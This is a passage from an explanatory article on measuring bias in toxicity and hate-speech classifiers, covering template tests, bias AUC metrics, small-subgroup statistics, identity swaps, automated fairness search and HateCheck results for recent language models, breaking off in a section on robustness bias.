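The gap of 33 points comes entirely from the choice of cases. Testers can avoid this by using the same templates for every group, as HateCheck does, or they can adjust for the difference in cases if they already have results. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reweighting the whole dataset to match one group's mix of cases, then comparing the outcome with that group's actual result. Here, reweighting the suite to group B's mix gives a false positive rate of 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 60% = 49%, which equals group B's actual rate, so no gap remains after the adjustment.

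Differences like these also occur outside hand-written suites. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a US government evaluation in which face recognition systems failed to match pairs of photographs more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. According to the evaluation's report, this could be due to differences in the time between the two photographs in each pair.

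A gap between groups may still do harm even when it can be explained. If people in group B quote hate more often, perhaps because they receive more of it, a detector that flags quotations will remove more of their harmless posts. The adjustment helps developers decide what to fix, in this case the handling of quotations. It does not measure overall quality, so a detector that wrongly flags 60% of quotations in every group would pass the adjusted comparison. Pfohl and colleagues warn that such comparisons can mislead when the model is poor.

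### The first balanced template test for toxicity

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences like "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all training comments. If about 10% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, more than half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic.

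Their held-out test set was poorly suited to measuring the problem. It had 31,866 comments, but at the frequencies in the training data, only about 160 would contain "gay", 13 would contain "lesbian" and six would contain "transgender". Some of those would be toxic, leaving even fewer harmless examples for estimating a false positive rate.

They therefore generated 77,000 cases by putting 50 identity terms into templates. Half were harmless, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", and half were toxic, such as "I hate all [identity]". This gave about 1,500 cases per term, evenly split between the classes. To summarise the results, they added up how far each term's error rates were from the overall rates. If *T* is the set of terms,

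false positive equality difference = sum over *t* in *T* of |FPR − FPRₜ|

false negative equality difference = sum over *t* in *T* of |FNR − FNRₜ|

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates on the whole template set, and FPRₜ and FNRₜ are the rates on cases containing the term *t*.

To reduce the bias, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the terms that appeared too often in toxic comments. Because short comments were more often toxic, they balanced each range of lengths separately. A control model received the same number of randomly chosen passages. They trained each version ten times, and these were the results:

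| Training data | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 |
| Random passages added | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 |
| Balanced passages added | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 |

With 50 terms, a single model's equality difference can't exceed 50, so these sums evidently combine all ten training runs. If so, the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to 11, with almost no loss in ordinary performance. The control shows that the extra text alone didn't cause the improvement.

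The equality difference has several weaknesses as a summary. It grows with the number of terms, so testers can only use it to compare models on the same list. It is zero even if the classifier flags every harmless sentence for every term. Because it uses absolute values, it doesn't show which terms have too many errors and which have unusually few. It also depends on the wording of the templates. When Seshadri and colleagues added up gaps in false negative rates this way, rewording five templates more than doubled the total.

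### Why Jigsaw's researchers replaced pinned AUC

The equality differences require a threshold, but many services use the scores themselves, for instance to decide which comments moderators read first. AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores above a random harmless one, avoids the threshold. Calculating it separately for each group can miss a serious bias, however, as these invented scores show:

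| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Comments mentioning the group | 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Other comments | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |

In each row, every toxic comment scores above every harmless one, so both AUCs are 1. But no single threshold separates toxic from harmless comments in both rows. A threshold of 0.55 makes no mistakes on comments that don't mention the group, but it flags two of the three harmless comments that do. Raising the threshold to 0.82 removes all mistakes on comments that mention the group, but the classifier then misses every toxic comment that doesn't.

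Dixon and colleagues proposed pinned AUC to detect such shifts. It is the AUC on a mixture of comments that mention one group and an equal number drawn from all comments. If the second row represents all comments, the mixture contains 36 pairs of one harmless and one toxic comment. The classifier ranks 33 of them correctly, so pinned AUC is 0.92.

Each of the three errors pairs a harmless comment that mentions the group with a toxic one that doesn't, so pinned AUC depends on how common such pairs are, even when the classifier's bias is the same. If typical scores stayed the same but the group had one harmless and five toxic comments, such pairs would make up 3 of the 32 pairs, and pinned AUC would average 0.97. With five harmless comments and one toxic one, they would make up 15 of the 32, and pinned AUC would average 0.84.

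Pinned AUC can change with a group's balance of toxic and harmless comments, even when the model stays the same. The metric's inventors demonstrated this flaw in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They removed half of the harmless cases containing "gay" from the template test, and the pinned AUC of Perspective's first toxicity model on that term rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Pinned AUC works when every group has the same balance, as in the original template test, but this is rare in real comments. The inventors recommended using a newer set of measures instead.

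### Three AUCs and two equality gaps

Borkan and colleagues split the comparison into separate parts. In their terms, the subgroup is the set of comments that mention the group, the background is the rest, and toxic comments are positive. Here are the five measures for the scores above:

| Measure | Comments it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Harmless and toxic comments mentioning the group | 1.00 |
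| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | Harmless comments mentioning the group and toxic background comments | 0.67 |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | Toxic comments mentioning the group and harmless background comments | 1.00 |
| Negative average equality gap | Harmless comments in the subgroup and background | 0.50 |
| Positive average equality gap | Toxic comments in the subgroup and background | 0.50 |

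A low BPSN AUC means many thresholds will produce false positives for the group, and a low BNSP AUC means many will produce false negatives. A low subgroup AUC means the classifier has trouble telling toxic from harmless comments within the group. None of the three metrics depends on the ratio of toxic to harmless comments, because each compares one set of harmless comments with one set of toxic ones.

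The equality gaps compare comments of the same class:

average equality gap = ½ − *P*(a background comment scores above a subgroup comment)

The gap is zero if a comment from the subgroup and one from outside it are equally likely to score higher, and it reaches 0.5 if the subgroup's comments always score higher. It can detect a bias too small to affect the AUCs. If the harmless comments mentioning the group had scored 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, all three AUCs would be 1, but the negative gap would still be 0.5. Whether this matters depends on the threshold. At 0.50 the classifier would make no mistakes on those comments, while at 0.33 it would wrongly flag all three.

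Borkan and colleagues used the template test to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with a later one that had received extra harmless training data:

| Term | BPSN AUC, first model | BPSN AUC, later model | Negative gap, first model | Negative gap, later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

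In the first model, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group. The later model mostly fixed this order, but the negative gaps hardly changed, so it still scored harmless sentences with these words higher than other harmless sentences.

They also tested both models on real comments. They collected 1.8 million comments labelled for toxicity and had people label the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them. Human labels cover phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of terms would miss. The AUCs were lower and more varied than on the templates, though the groups with the worst results were largely the same. The later model clearly improved on short comments, where Jigsaw had concentrated its extra training data, but changed much less across comments of all lengths. The template results were therefore useful for finding which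 groups had problems, but did not reliably show how far the fix had solved them.

These measures are still averages over each group's comments. In the equal-rates example, suppose the blocked posts with reclaimed slurs score above every toxic post in the background, and group B's other harmless posts score below all of those toxic posts. The group's BPSN AUC would be 0.95, which few people would find alarming. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey by Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), lists a metric that combines the bias AUCs into a generalised mean. A single number makes models easier to rank, but it also hides whether a group has too many false positives or too many false negatives.

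### Groups too small to measure

A disaggregated evaluation reports a system's performance separately for each group. Barocas and colleagues recommend also reporting it for combinations of groups. *Gender Shades*, a study of software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph, found higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women or darker-skinned people overall. Two existing datasets were unsuitable for the study because only 7.4% and 4.4% of their images showed darker-skinned women. The researchers built a more balanced dataset from the official photographs of members of six national parliaments, for much the same reason that Dixon and colleagues wrote templates.

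Groups shrink quickly as testers combine attributes. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, give the example of a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only six Hispanic women over 80. Even if a classifier made no errors on those six patients, the 95% Wilson interval for its error rate would extend to 39%.

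Some tools and metrics leave out the smallest groups or give them little weight. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing model performance, lets users set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. These limits prevent unreliable estimates but also exclude the people whose results are least certain. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) criticise a metric that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. A gap of 100 percentage points for a group that makes up 0.1% of the population then counts the same as a gap of 0.2 points for a group that makes up half of it.

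Herlihy and colleagues instead borrow information from related groups. They fit a regression that predicts each group's result from its race, age and gender, along with features such as its average number of hospital visits. A penalty pulls the estimates towards a common value unless the data support a difference. For groups of 25 or fewer, the estimates were much closer to the true values than separate averages were, and the confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower. However, if the classifier fails on one small group in a way it doesn't on related ones, the penalty will tend to hide the difference. Some intervals also remained very wide. Herlihy and colleagues conclude that their samples were too small to settle whether false negative rates differed, and that this isn't evidence of equal performance.

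Ferrara and colleagues calculate how large a group must be for a test to detect discrimination against it. They compare each group with everyone outside it and use a small-sample method when any of the four combinations of group and decision has fewer than 30 people. If a lender refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused, before the test can show discrimination. A fair lender with that refusal rate would refuse all of 35 randomly chosen applicants about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), which is roughly the limit for one side of a two-sided test at the 5% level.

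When a decision is rare, a small sample can show that a group receives it too often, but it takes many more cases to show that a group receives it too seldom. If a detector flags 5% of harmless posts, the probability of two or more flags among five independent posts from a group is about 2.3%. But it would take about 72 posts without a flag to show that the detector favours a group. A complete failure can therefore stand out even in a tiny sample, as long as the testers have chosen the right posts. When they check dozens of groups, they will need to correct for multiple tests because some groups will look bad by chance.

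*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses a score that counts only the part of a gap that sampling variation can't explain. If a gap of 12 points has a confidence interval from 4 to 20, the score is 4. If a gap of 30 points has an interval from −5 to 65, the score is 0. This stops developers from sacrificing accuracy to correct gaps that may be noise. But a score of 0 can mean either that the groups get equal treatment or that there isn't enough data to tell, which will usually be the case for the smallest groups.

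Ajarra and Basu's program can reduce the number of queries an outside auditor has to send to a company's model. It selects informative inputs from a pool of unlabelled examples and estimates how the model's decisions compare between groups, without reconstructing the whole model. However, the pool has to represent the people the model serves. If it contains no examples from a rare group, careful selection among the others won't show how the model treats that group.

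### Choosing between representative data and targeted tests

Measuring how much harm a classifier does to a group requires representative data, because the harm depends on how often the group writes or receives each kind of post. A representative sample may contain too few examples of a particular kind of post to show whether the classifier can handle it, so checking that requires targeted tests.

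| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Does one group of authors lose more harmless posts than another? | False positive rates by author's group, on a representative sample |
| Does the service catch hate against each group equally often? | False negative rates by target group, on a representative sample |
| Does the classifier block a harmless way of speaking entirely? | A functional test for that way of speaking |
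| Does a gap come from the classifier or from different kinds of post? | The same cases for every group, or results adjusted for the mix |
| Does the name of a group change the decision by itself? | Identity swaps |

A representative sample has to come from the service's own traffic, and for the first question it also needs reliable information about who wrote each post. Posts that researchers found by searching for hate words aren't representative. Pfohl and colleagues show that when data are unrepresentative because of how they were selected, comparisons between groups can be invalid unless the analyst knows how the selection worked.

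Barocas and colleagues also distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible disparities, from confirmatory ones, which test a stated hypothesis and account for everything else that could affect the result. They regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory. If testers of a text classifier find an unexpected gap between groups on representative data, they can form a hypothesis, such as that the classifier mishandles reclaimed slurs, and write matched cases to check it.

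If a functional test shows that a detector flags every reclaimed slur, a sample of group B's posts can show how often its members use them. If reclaimed slurs appear in 5% of the group's harmless posts, this failure accounts for the group's entire false positive rate, and fixing it would reduce that rate to zero. Group A's rate would remain at 5%, so the metric would then show a five-point gap in group B's favour.

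## What does changing only the group named in an input reveal?

An identity swap changes only the group named in an input and compares the classifier's decisions before and after, so any difference between them comes from the group named. Averages for whole groups can't isolate this effect, because people write different kinds of comments about different groups. But a swap shows only whether the classifier treats the two inputs alike, and the classifier may be wrong about both.

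### Measuring the effect of a swap

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. Let Φ(*x*) be the set of swapped versions of an input *x*. They call a classifier *f* counterfactually fair if, for every *x* and every *x′* in Φ(*x*),

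|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is the largest difference in scores that the testers will accept. Counterfactual token fairness is the version of this rule in which every swap exchanges two identity terms from a fixed list. To measure how far a classifier is from meeting it, they calculate

gap(*x*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| over all *x′* in Φ(*x*)

and average the gaps over all comments that contain a listed term. The same classifier scored the sentence 0.28 with "Jewish", 0.46 with "Muslim" and 0.04 with "Christian". If those three and "straight" were the only swaps, the gap for "Some people are gay" would be 0.78.

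Garg and colleagues trained the classifier on Wikipedia comments and tested it on harmless comments from another forum. They used only comments of up to ten words or punctuation marks, because swaps in short comments are more likely to make sense. They also tried three ways to reduce the gap. One replaced every identity term with the same placeholder, one added swapped copies of comments to the training data, and one penalised the model during training for scoring swapped versions differently. They kept some terms out of all three methods to see whether the improvement would carry over:

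| Training method | Gap, 35 main terms | Gap, terms kept back | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Strong penalty | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The placeholder model has a gap of zero on the main terms, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags both sentences, so it achieves equality by making the same mistake about straight people. The models also improved much less on the terms that Garg and colleagues held out, so a tester should include some terms that the developers did not use. An ordinary test would not have revealed these problems, because all the models had an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964.

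### Swaps that should change the decision

A classifier that flags "That's so gay" but not "That's so straight" is probably right, because only the first is a common insult, but an identity-swap test would count the difference as a failure. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expect fewer of them among harmless comments, because a toxic comment may be toxic only because it applies a stereotype to a particular group, and most swaps then remove the insult. They therefore concentrated on harmless comments, although a swap can make even these toxic, as when "black power" becomes "white power".

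Forcing a classifier to ignore these differences can make it miss more toxic comments. The model trained with the strong penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinarily trained model caught, and caught 20 that the other missed. One of the researchers judged that the swap was asymmetric, meaning that the choice of group mattered, in 27 of the 83 comments (about a third) and in none of the 20.

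One remedy is to discard swaps that don't fit the sentence. In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) give the example of a comment telling Mexicans to go back to their countries, which remains hateful if "Mexicans" is replaced with "Hispanics" but not with "women". Their program uses GPT-2 to estimate the probability of each version and keeps a swap only if the new version is at least as probable as the original. On a dataset of posts from the social network Gab, training with only these swaps kept a detector's F1 at 73.3%, the same as with ordinary training. Training with every swap of the harmless posts lowered it to 70.0%.

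The evidence that the filter picks the right swaps is weaker. When the researchers themselves chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence's hatefulness and plausibility, they agreed with the program 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A rare word also makes a sentence less probable, so the filter may discard swaps to groups that people seldom write about, which would be a serious fault in a test of rare inputs.

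More recent work uses a language model to choose the replacement. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used a model to generate 15,175 swapped posts with terms of its own and 21,562 with terms from a fixed list. This makes it easier to produce swaps outside English, but someone still has to decide whether each swapped post should keep its label.

### Swapping the names of people

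The same method can test whether a classifier's scores depend on which individual is named. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, found that a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. They then took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, replaced a "he" or "she" in each comment with the names of controversial public figures, and compared the scores.

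On average, the highest and lowest toxicity scores for the same comment differed by a little over 0.10. Some names raised scores by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered them by almost 0.02. These differences are small, but many comments score close to the threshold. To count changed decisions, let *A* be the comments that the model flags with the original pronoun and *B* those that it flags with a given name. The researchers calculated

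label distance = 1 − (comments in both *A* and *B*) / (comments in *A* or *B*)

and averaged it over the names. The result was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Of the comments that the model flagged in at least one version, 10% to 40% therefore got a different decision in the other. Some of these changes may come from replacing a pronoun with any name at all, and the researchers chose controversial people because their names were likely to have strong associations. Ordinary names might have less effect.

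Changing a name can also change what a sentence means. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should not get the same sentiment score. They argue that a consistent pattern across many comments is still a sign of bias if the comments are varied enough.

### Searching for discriminatory decisions in records

Identity swaps apply the principle of individual fairness from *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), that a classifier should treat two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. This requires a way to measure similarity. For tabular data, such as loan applications, testers usually treat two records as similar if they differ only in a protected attribute such as gender. A record is discriminatory if changing that attribute changes the decision.

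A program can check this without knowing the correct decision, so it can search through huge numbers of invented records. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, introduced a search program called Aequitas, which works in two stages:

1. It draws records at random, tries every value of the protected attribute in each, and keeps the records for which the decision changes.
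2. It starts from each of these records and repeatedly raises or lowers one other attribute by one unit, checking for discrimination each time. In its most effective version, it gradually favours the attributes and directions that have worked before.

The second stage relies on classifiers usually making similar decisions for similar records. If changing a person's gender changes the decision, changing the gender of an otherwise identical person who is a year older probably will too.

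Udeshi and colleagues tested six classifiers that used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with gender as the protected attribute. The table gives the share of generated records that were discriminatory:

| Classifier | Random search | Aequitas |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.18% | 1.2% |
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 3.5% | 70.3% |
| Neural network | 0.35% | 2.9% |
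| Decision tree | 0.49% | 6.7% |
| Random forest | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| Random forest and decision tree combined | 8.2% | 37.9% |

In *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) replaced the random steps with a gradient search. Their program, ADF, pairs a real record with a copy whose protected attribute is changed to the value that alters the score most. It then uses the gradients to move both records together towards the decision boundary until they fall on opposite sides. After that, it looks for more such pairs by changing the attributes that affect the scores least, so that the two decisions are likely to stay different.

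In one example, the model gave the same decision for a man in the census data and for a woman with an otherwise identical record. ADF then changed five other attributes, including the working week, which it raised from 40 hours to 41, and the two decisions differed. Changing the hours back to 40 gave a second discriminatory record. ADF had also changed the code for a missing native country into the code for an actual country, because it treats such codes as ordinary numbers.

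Across six combinations of dataset and protected attribute, an average of 40.9% of the distinct records ADF generated were discriminatory, compared with 18.2% for Aequitas. ADF also found about 25 times as many discriminatory records. On the census data, 18% of ADF's records were discriminatory for gender and 52% for age. The difference may be partly because age has more possible values, which gives each record more chances to fail.

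None of these percentages estimates how many real people would get a different decision. The searches are designed to stay close to failures already found, and even random search draws from all possible combinations of attributes, including many that nobody has. *Latent Imitator* (2023) therefore also measures how closely the generated records match the distribution of real data. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) still defines the aim as finding as many distinct discriminatory records as possible.

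ADF's failure rate on text depends heavily on which comments it starts from. Zhang and colleagues took real comments that mentioned a country, religion, race or ethnic group. When the program changed only that mention, between 2% and 12% of the comments got a different decision, depending on the model and the attribute. This is their most useful figure for judging the classifiers, because the comments were real. When ADF reworded comments that had already failed this test, 91.7% of the new versions failed too, but so did 82.7% of versions reworded at random. The rewording was also crude. While testing a different ethnic term in one comment, the program replaced "Jews" with "Gypsies" as a supposed synonym.

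A discriminatory pair shows that the classifier used the protected attribute, but not which of the two decisions was wrong. Developers who want to retrain on these records need to find the correct labels some other way. Udeshi and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several classifiers, but the vote could repeat a bias the classifiers share.

### Why individual and group fairness can disagree

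Suppose a lender approves half of the applicants from each of two groups. In group A it approves the half most likely to repay, and in group B it picks half at random. Demographic parity holds, but a reliable applicant from group B may be refused while someone from group A with an identical record is approved. *Fairness Through Awareness* uses cases like this to argue that equal averages aren't enough to ensure fairness.

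Conversely, a lender's model that never receives an applicant's ethnicity will pass every test that changes only ethnicity, because its input stays the same. But if ethnic groups live in different parts of a city, the model can still refuse most members of one group because of their addresses. Udeshi and colleagues give this as the reason removing protected attributes does not make a classifier fair.

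Garg and colleagues make a similar point about text. If people write about two groups in entirely different contexts, a classifier can classify every real comment correctly, and so satisfy equalised odds, yet fail whenever a tester swaps the groups. Their strong penalty also had mixed effects on the group measures. The average gap between terms in the share of harmless comments correctly passed fell from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points, but the gap in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 8.2 to 11.2.

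Trying to equalise group averages might even create individual discrimination, because a classifier may have to treat the groups' records differently to make the averages match. This may explain why random search found about 20 times as many discriminatory records for the support vector machine designed to be fair as for the ordinary one, though Udeshi and colleagues did not test this explanation. A tester who cares about both group and individual fairness has to measure both.

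### HateCheck's results by target group

HateCheck's templates amount to a large set of identity swaps with labels that people have checked. For each of its seven groups, it contains the same 421 sentences with only the group's name changed. Röttger and colleagues reported these accuracies for the detectors they tested in 2020 and 2021:

| Group named | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
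|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 23.0% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 25.9% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 26.6% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 27.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 25.9% |

Both BERT models were much less accurate for some groups than for others. The model trained on more tweets did better on women but worst of all on disabled people, a weakness the other model did not have.

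Perspective's accuracy was almost equal across groups, but 325 of the 421 sentences are hateful, so a detector that flagged everything would score 77.2% for every group. Perspective scored only about three points higher. SiftNinja's accuracy was also fairly consistent, because it missed most hate against every group. These accuracies count missed hate and false alarms together.

### The same sentences with newer language models

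Wang and Song separated the two errors when they ran the 421 templates on four language models in September 2026. Let *e*(*t*, *g*) be 1 if the model gets template *t* wrong when it names group *g*, and 0 if it gets it right. The excess error of group *g* is

average over all *t* of [*e*(*t*, *g*) − average of *e*(*t*, *h*) over the other six groups *h*]

They calculated this separately for the 325 hateful templates and the 96 harmless ones. If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it names women, that template contributes 1 to the average for women. If the model misses the sentence for all seven groups, the template contributes 0, since the difficulty lies in the sentence. These are the results for missed hate against women, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

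| Model | Balanced accuracy on HateCheck | Hateful templates where the group changed the decision | Excess misses for women, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless cases. The most accurate model, DeepSeek, had the second largest gap, and the least accurate, MiniMax, had the smallest. Hy4 missed 32 hateful sentences about women, or 9.8%. This was 8.3 points above its average for the other groups, which implies that it missed about five of the same sentences, on average, when they named another group. The 27 extra misses lowered its balanced accuracy by only about half a percentage point, so that score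 alone would have given a developer no reason to suspect them.

Hy4 also missed hate against immigrants 2.9 points more often than hate against other groups. Apart from the gaps for women, the confidence interval for every other combination of model and group included zero.

### What the models gave as their reasons

Wang and Song asked each model for a short explanation with every decision. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of a specific individual. It classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group.

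To count such contrasts, a program searched the explanations for phrases that denied an attack on a group or called the attack personal. Such phrases appeared in 56% to 73% of the explanations for sentences about women that DeepSeek, GLM and Hy4 had missed, but in at most 7% when the models correctly classified the same sentences about other groups. Hy4 missed 30 templates for women that it classified correctly for at least one other group. In 22 of them, it read the sentence as personal when it was about women but mentioned a protected group when it was about someone else. DeepSeek did this in 9 of 16 such templates and GLM in 4 of 6.

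A model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its decision, and Wang and Song treat the explanations only as the models' stated criteria. These criteria can still help a tester decide what to check next.

Some of the swaps may not be fully symmetric. "Woman" is an everyday word for a person, while "trans person" mentions a characteristic that speakers often leave out. A threat to kill "that woman" may therefore be less clearly about her group than a threat to kill "that trans person", although HateCheck labels both as hateful. This can't explain all the misses, since Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which plainly attacks a group.

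### Why a definition did not fix the gap

The models' instructions mentioned hate speech without defining it, so the models might have been using a definition that left women out. Wang and Song repeated the test with a prompt that included HateCheck's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics.

The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for DeepSeek's change ran from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5. The definition may have helped somewhat, but a clear gap remained for both models. DeepSeek still described the threat to kill "that woman" as aimed at an individual, not at her as a member of a protected group.

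The definition made Hy4 worse on immigrants. Its excess rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and it missed 13 sentences it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the definition's list. The list includes national origin, which is how HateCheck categorizes immigrants, but it doesn't mention them by name. Developers who add a definition to a prompt should rerun the swaps for every group, including those that had no problem before.

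Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers would not close the gap for women either, because the models' stated confidence in their wrong answers did not differ systematically between groups. MiniMax's stated confidence was at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors.

### False alarms and paired scores

Most differences in false alarms between groups were not caused by the group's name. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless HateCheck cases about Black people, and no more than 3.6% for any other group. On the shared templates alone, its excess for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the 13 harmless cases about Black people that it flagged contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. The group's name had little to do with those eight errors, but they still matter to Black people who use the words. With only 96 harmless templates, the test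 could have missed moderate effects of the name itself.

As noted earlier for contrast sets, the share of pairs with two correct answers added little information beyond the separate accuracies. This is almost unavoidable when errors are rare. If a model gets 98.7% of both the original and the edited sentences right, even a strong correlation of 0.55 between its errors raises the share of fully correct pairs by only 0.7 points over what independent errors would give.

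Hy4's errors had a correlation of 0.55 on pairs with the same correct label. Most of these pairs link a plain sentence to a misspelled version, and Hy4 tended to miss a hateful sentence about women in both forms. A tester who wants to know whether errors occur together should therefore report the correlation as well as the joint accuracy.

### How far the results extend

The gap for women appeared in fine-tuned BERT models in 2021 and again in much larger language models five years later, so it is unlikely to be specific to one system. But all of these results come from the same short, artificial English sentences. The four recent models Wang and Song tested all come from Chinese developers, and apart from adding the definition, they used only one wording of the instructions.

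Shared templates leave out some of the hate that differs most between groups. A sentence that makes sense for all seven groups can't contain a stereotype that people apply only to women. HateCheck also names only one group at a time, although one of Röttger and colleagues' interviewees described abuse aimed at her as a Black woman. A detector could treat all seven groups equally on the shared sentences and still miss most of the abuse specific to one group. Testing for that requires separate cases for each group, and the results will no longer show the effect of the name alone.

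## Is a classifier that resists attack equally robust for every group?

A classifier can have the same error rates for every group and still be easier to fool about one of them. Error rates and identity swaps compare decisions, so they don't measure how close an input came to getting a different one. If one group's inputs tend to lie near the boundary between two classes, an attacker needs only a small change to get them misclassified.

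### Equal accuracy, unequal distances

*Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) uses the term robustness bias for a classifier being easier to attack on one group than on another. It gives the example of a line that perfectly separates points of two classes. Each class contains members of two groups, shown as circles and crosses. An attacker who can move any point by a distance of up to τ can push 70% of the circles across the line but only 30% of the crosses. A different line also separates the classes perfectly, but the same attacker can push only 30% of each group across it. Both lines classify every original point correctly, so they get the same score on a metric like equalised odds.

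Let *d*(*x*) be the distance from input *x* to the nearest decision boundary. For a group *G*,

RB(*G*, τ) = |*P*(*d*(*x*) > τ | *x* in *G*, decision correct) − *P*(*d*(*x*) > τ | *x* not in *G*, decision correct)|

With the first line, 30% of the circles and 70% of the crosses are out of the attacker's reach, so the robustness bias is 0.4. With the second line, the bias is zero. The formula leaves out inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, because ordinary error rates count them.

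For a linear model, *d*(*x*) has an exact formula, but for a neural network testers have to estimate it. Nanda and colleagues estimated an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they ran two attacks that search for the smallest change that alters the decision, since the boundary can't be further away than the altered image. For the lower bound, they used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of an image and calculates a radius within which the averaged decision very probably stays the same. Strictly, this radius applies to the averaged classifier and not to the original network.

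They compared the methods on five networks and 151 groups, some defined by class and others by gender or ethnicity. The two attacks agreed on whether a group was more robust or less robust than the rest in 94% of cases. Smoothing agreed with the attacks at least 75% of the time on two face datasets and CIFAR-10, but not much more than half the time on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A claim that one group is less robust therefore deserves more trust when several methods support it.

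One of the face collections, UTKFace, labels each photograph with the person's age, gender and ethnicity, and the networks predicted the age group. According to the smoothing estimates, every fully trained network was less robust on photographs of Black people than on the others, and more robust on photographs of Asian people. For other groups, robustness was above average in some networks and below average in others, so the bias depends on the model as well as the data. Nanda and colleagues stress that predicting age from a face is a flawed task, and that they chose the dataset only to demonstrate unequal robustness.

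Robustness bias can affect people even without an attack, because accidental noise can also push an input across the decision boundary. Dooley (2022), in *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, tested commercial face detectors on images with simulated natural corruptions. The detectors were less robust for older, darker-skinned and masculine-presenting people, and for people in dim light.

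### How training against attacks widens gaps between classes

Training on adversarial images is one of the few defences that has held up against strong searches, but it does not protect all classes equally. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared it with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, allowing the attacker to change each pixel by up to 8/255. These are the error rates for the two hardest and the two easiest classes:

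| Class | Unaltered images, ordinary training | Unaltered images, adversarial training | Attacked images, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
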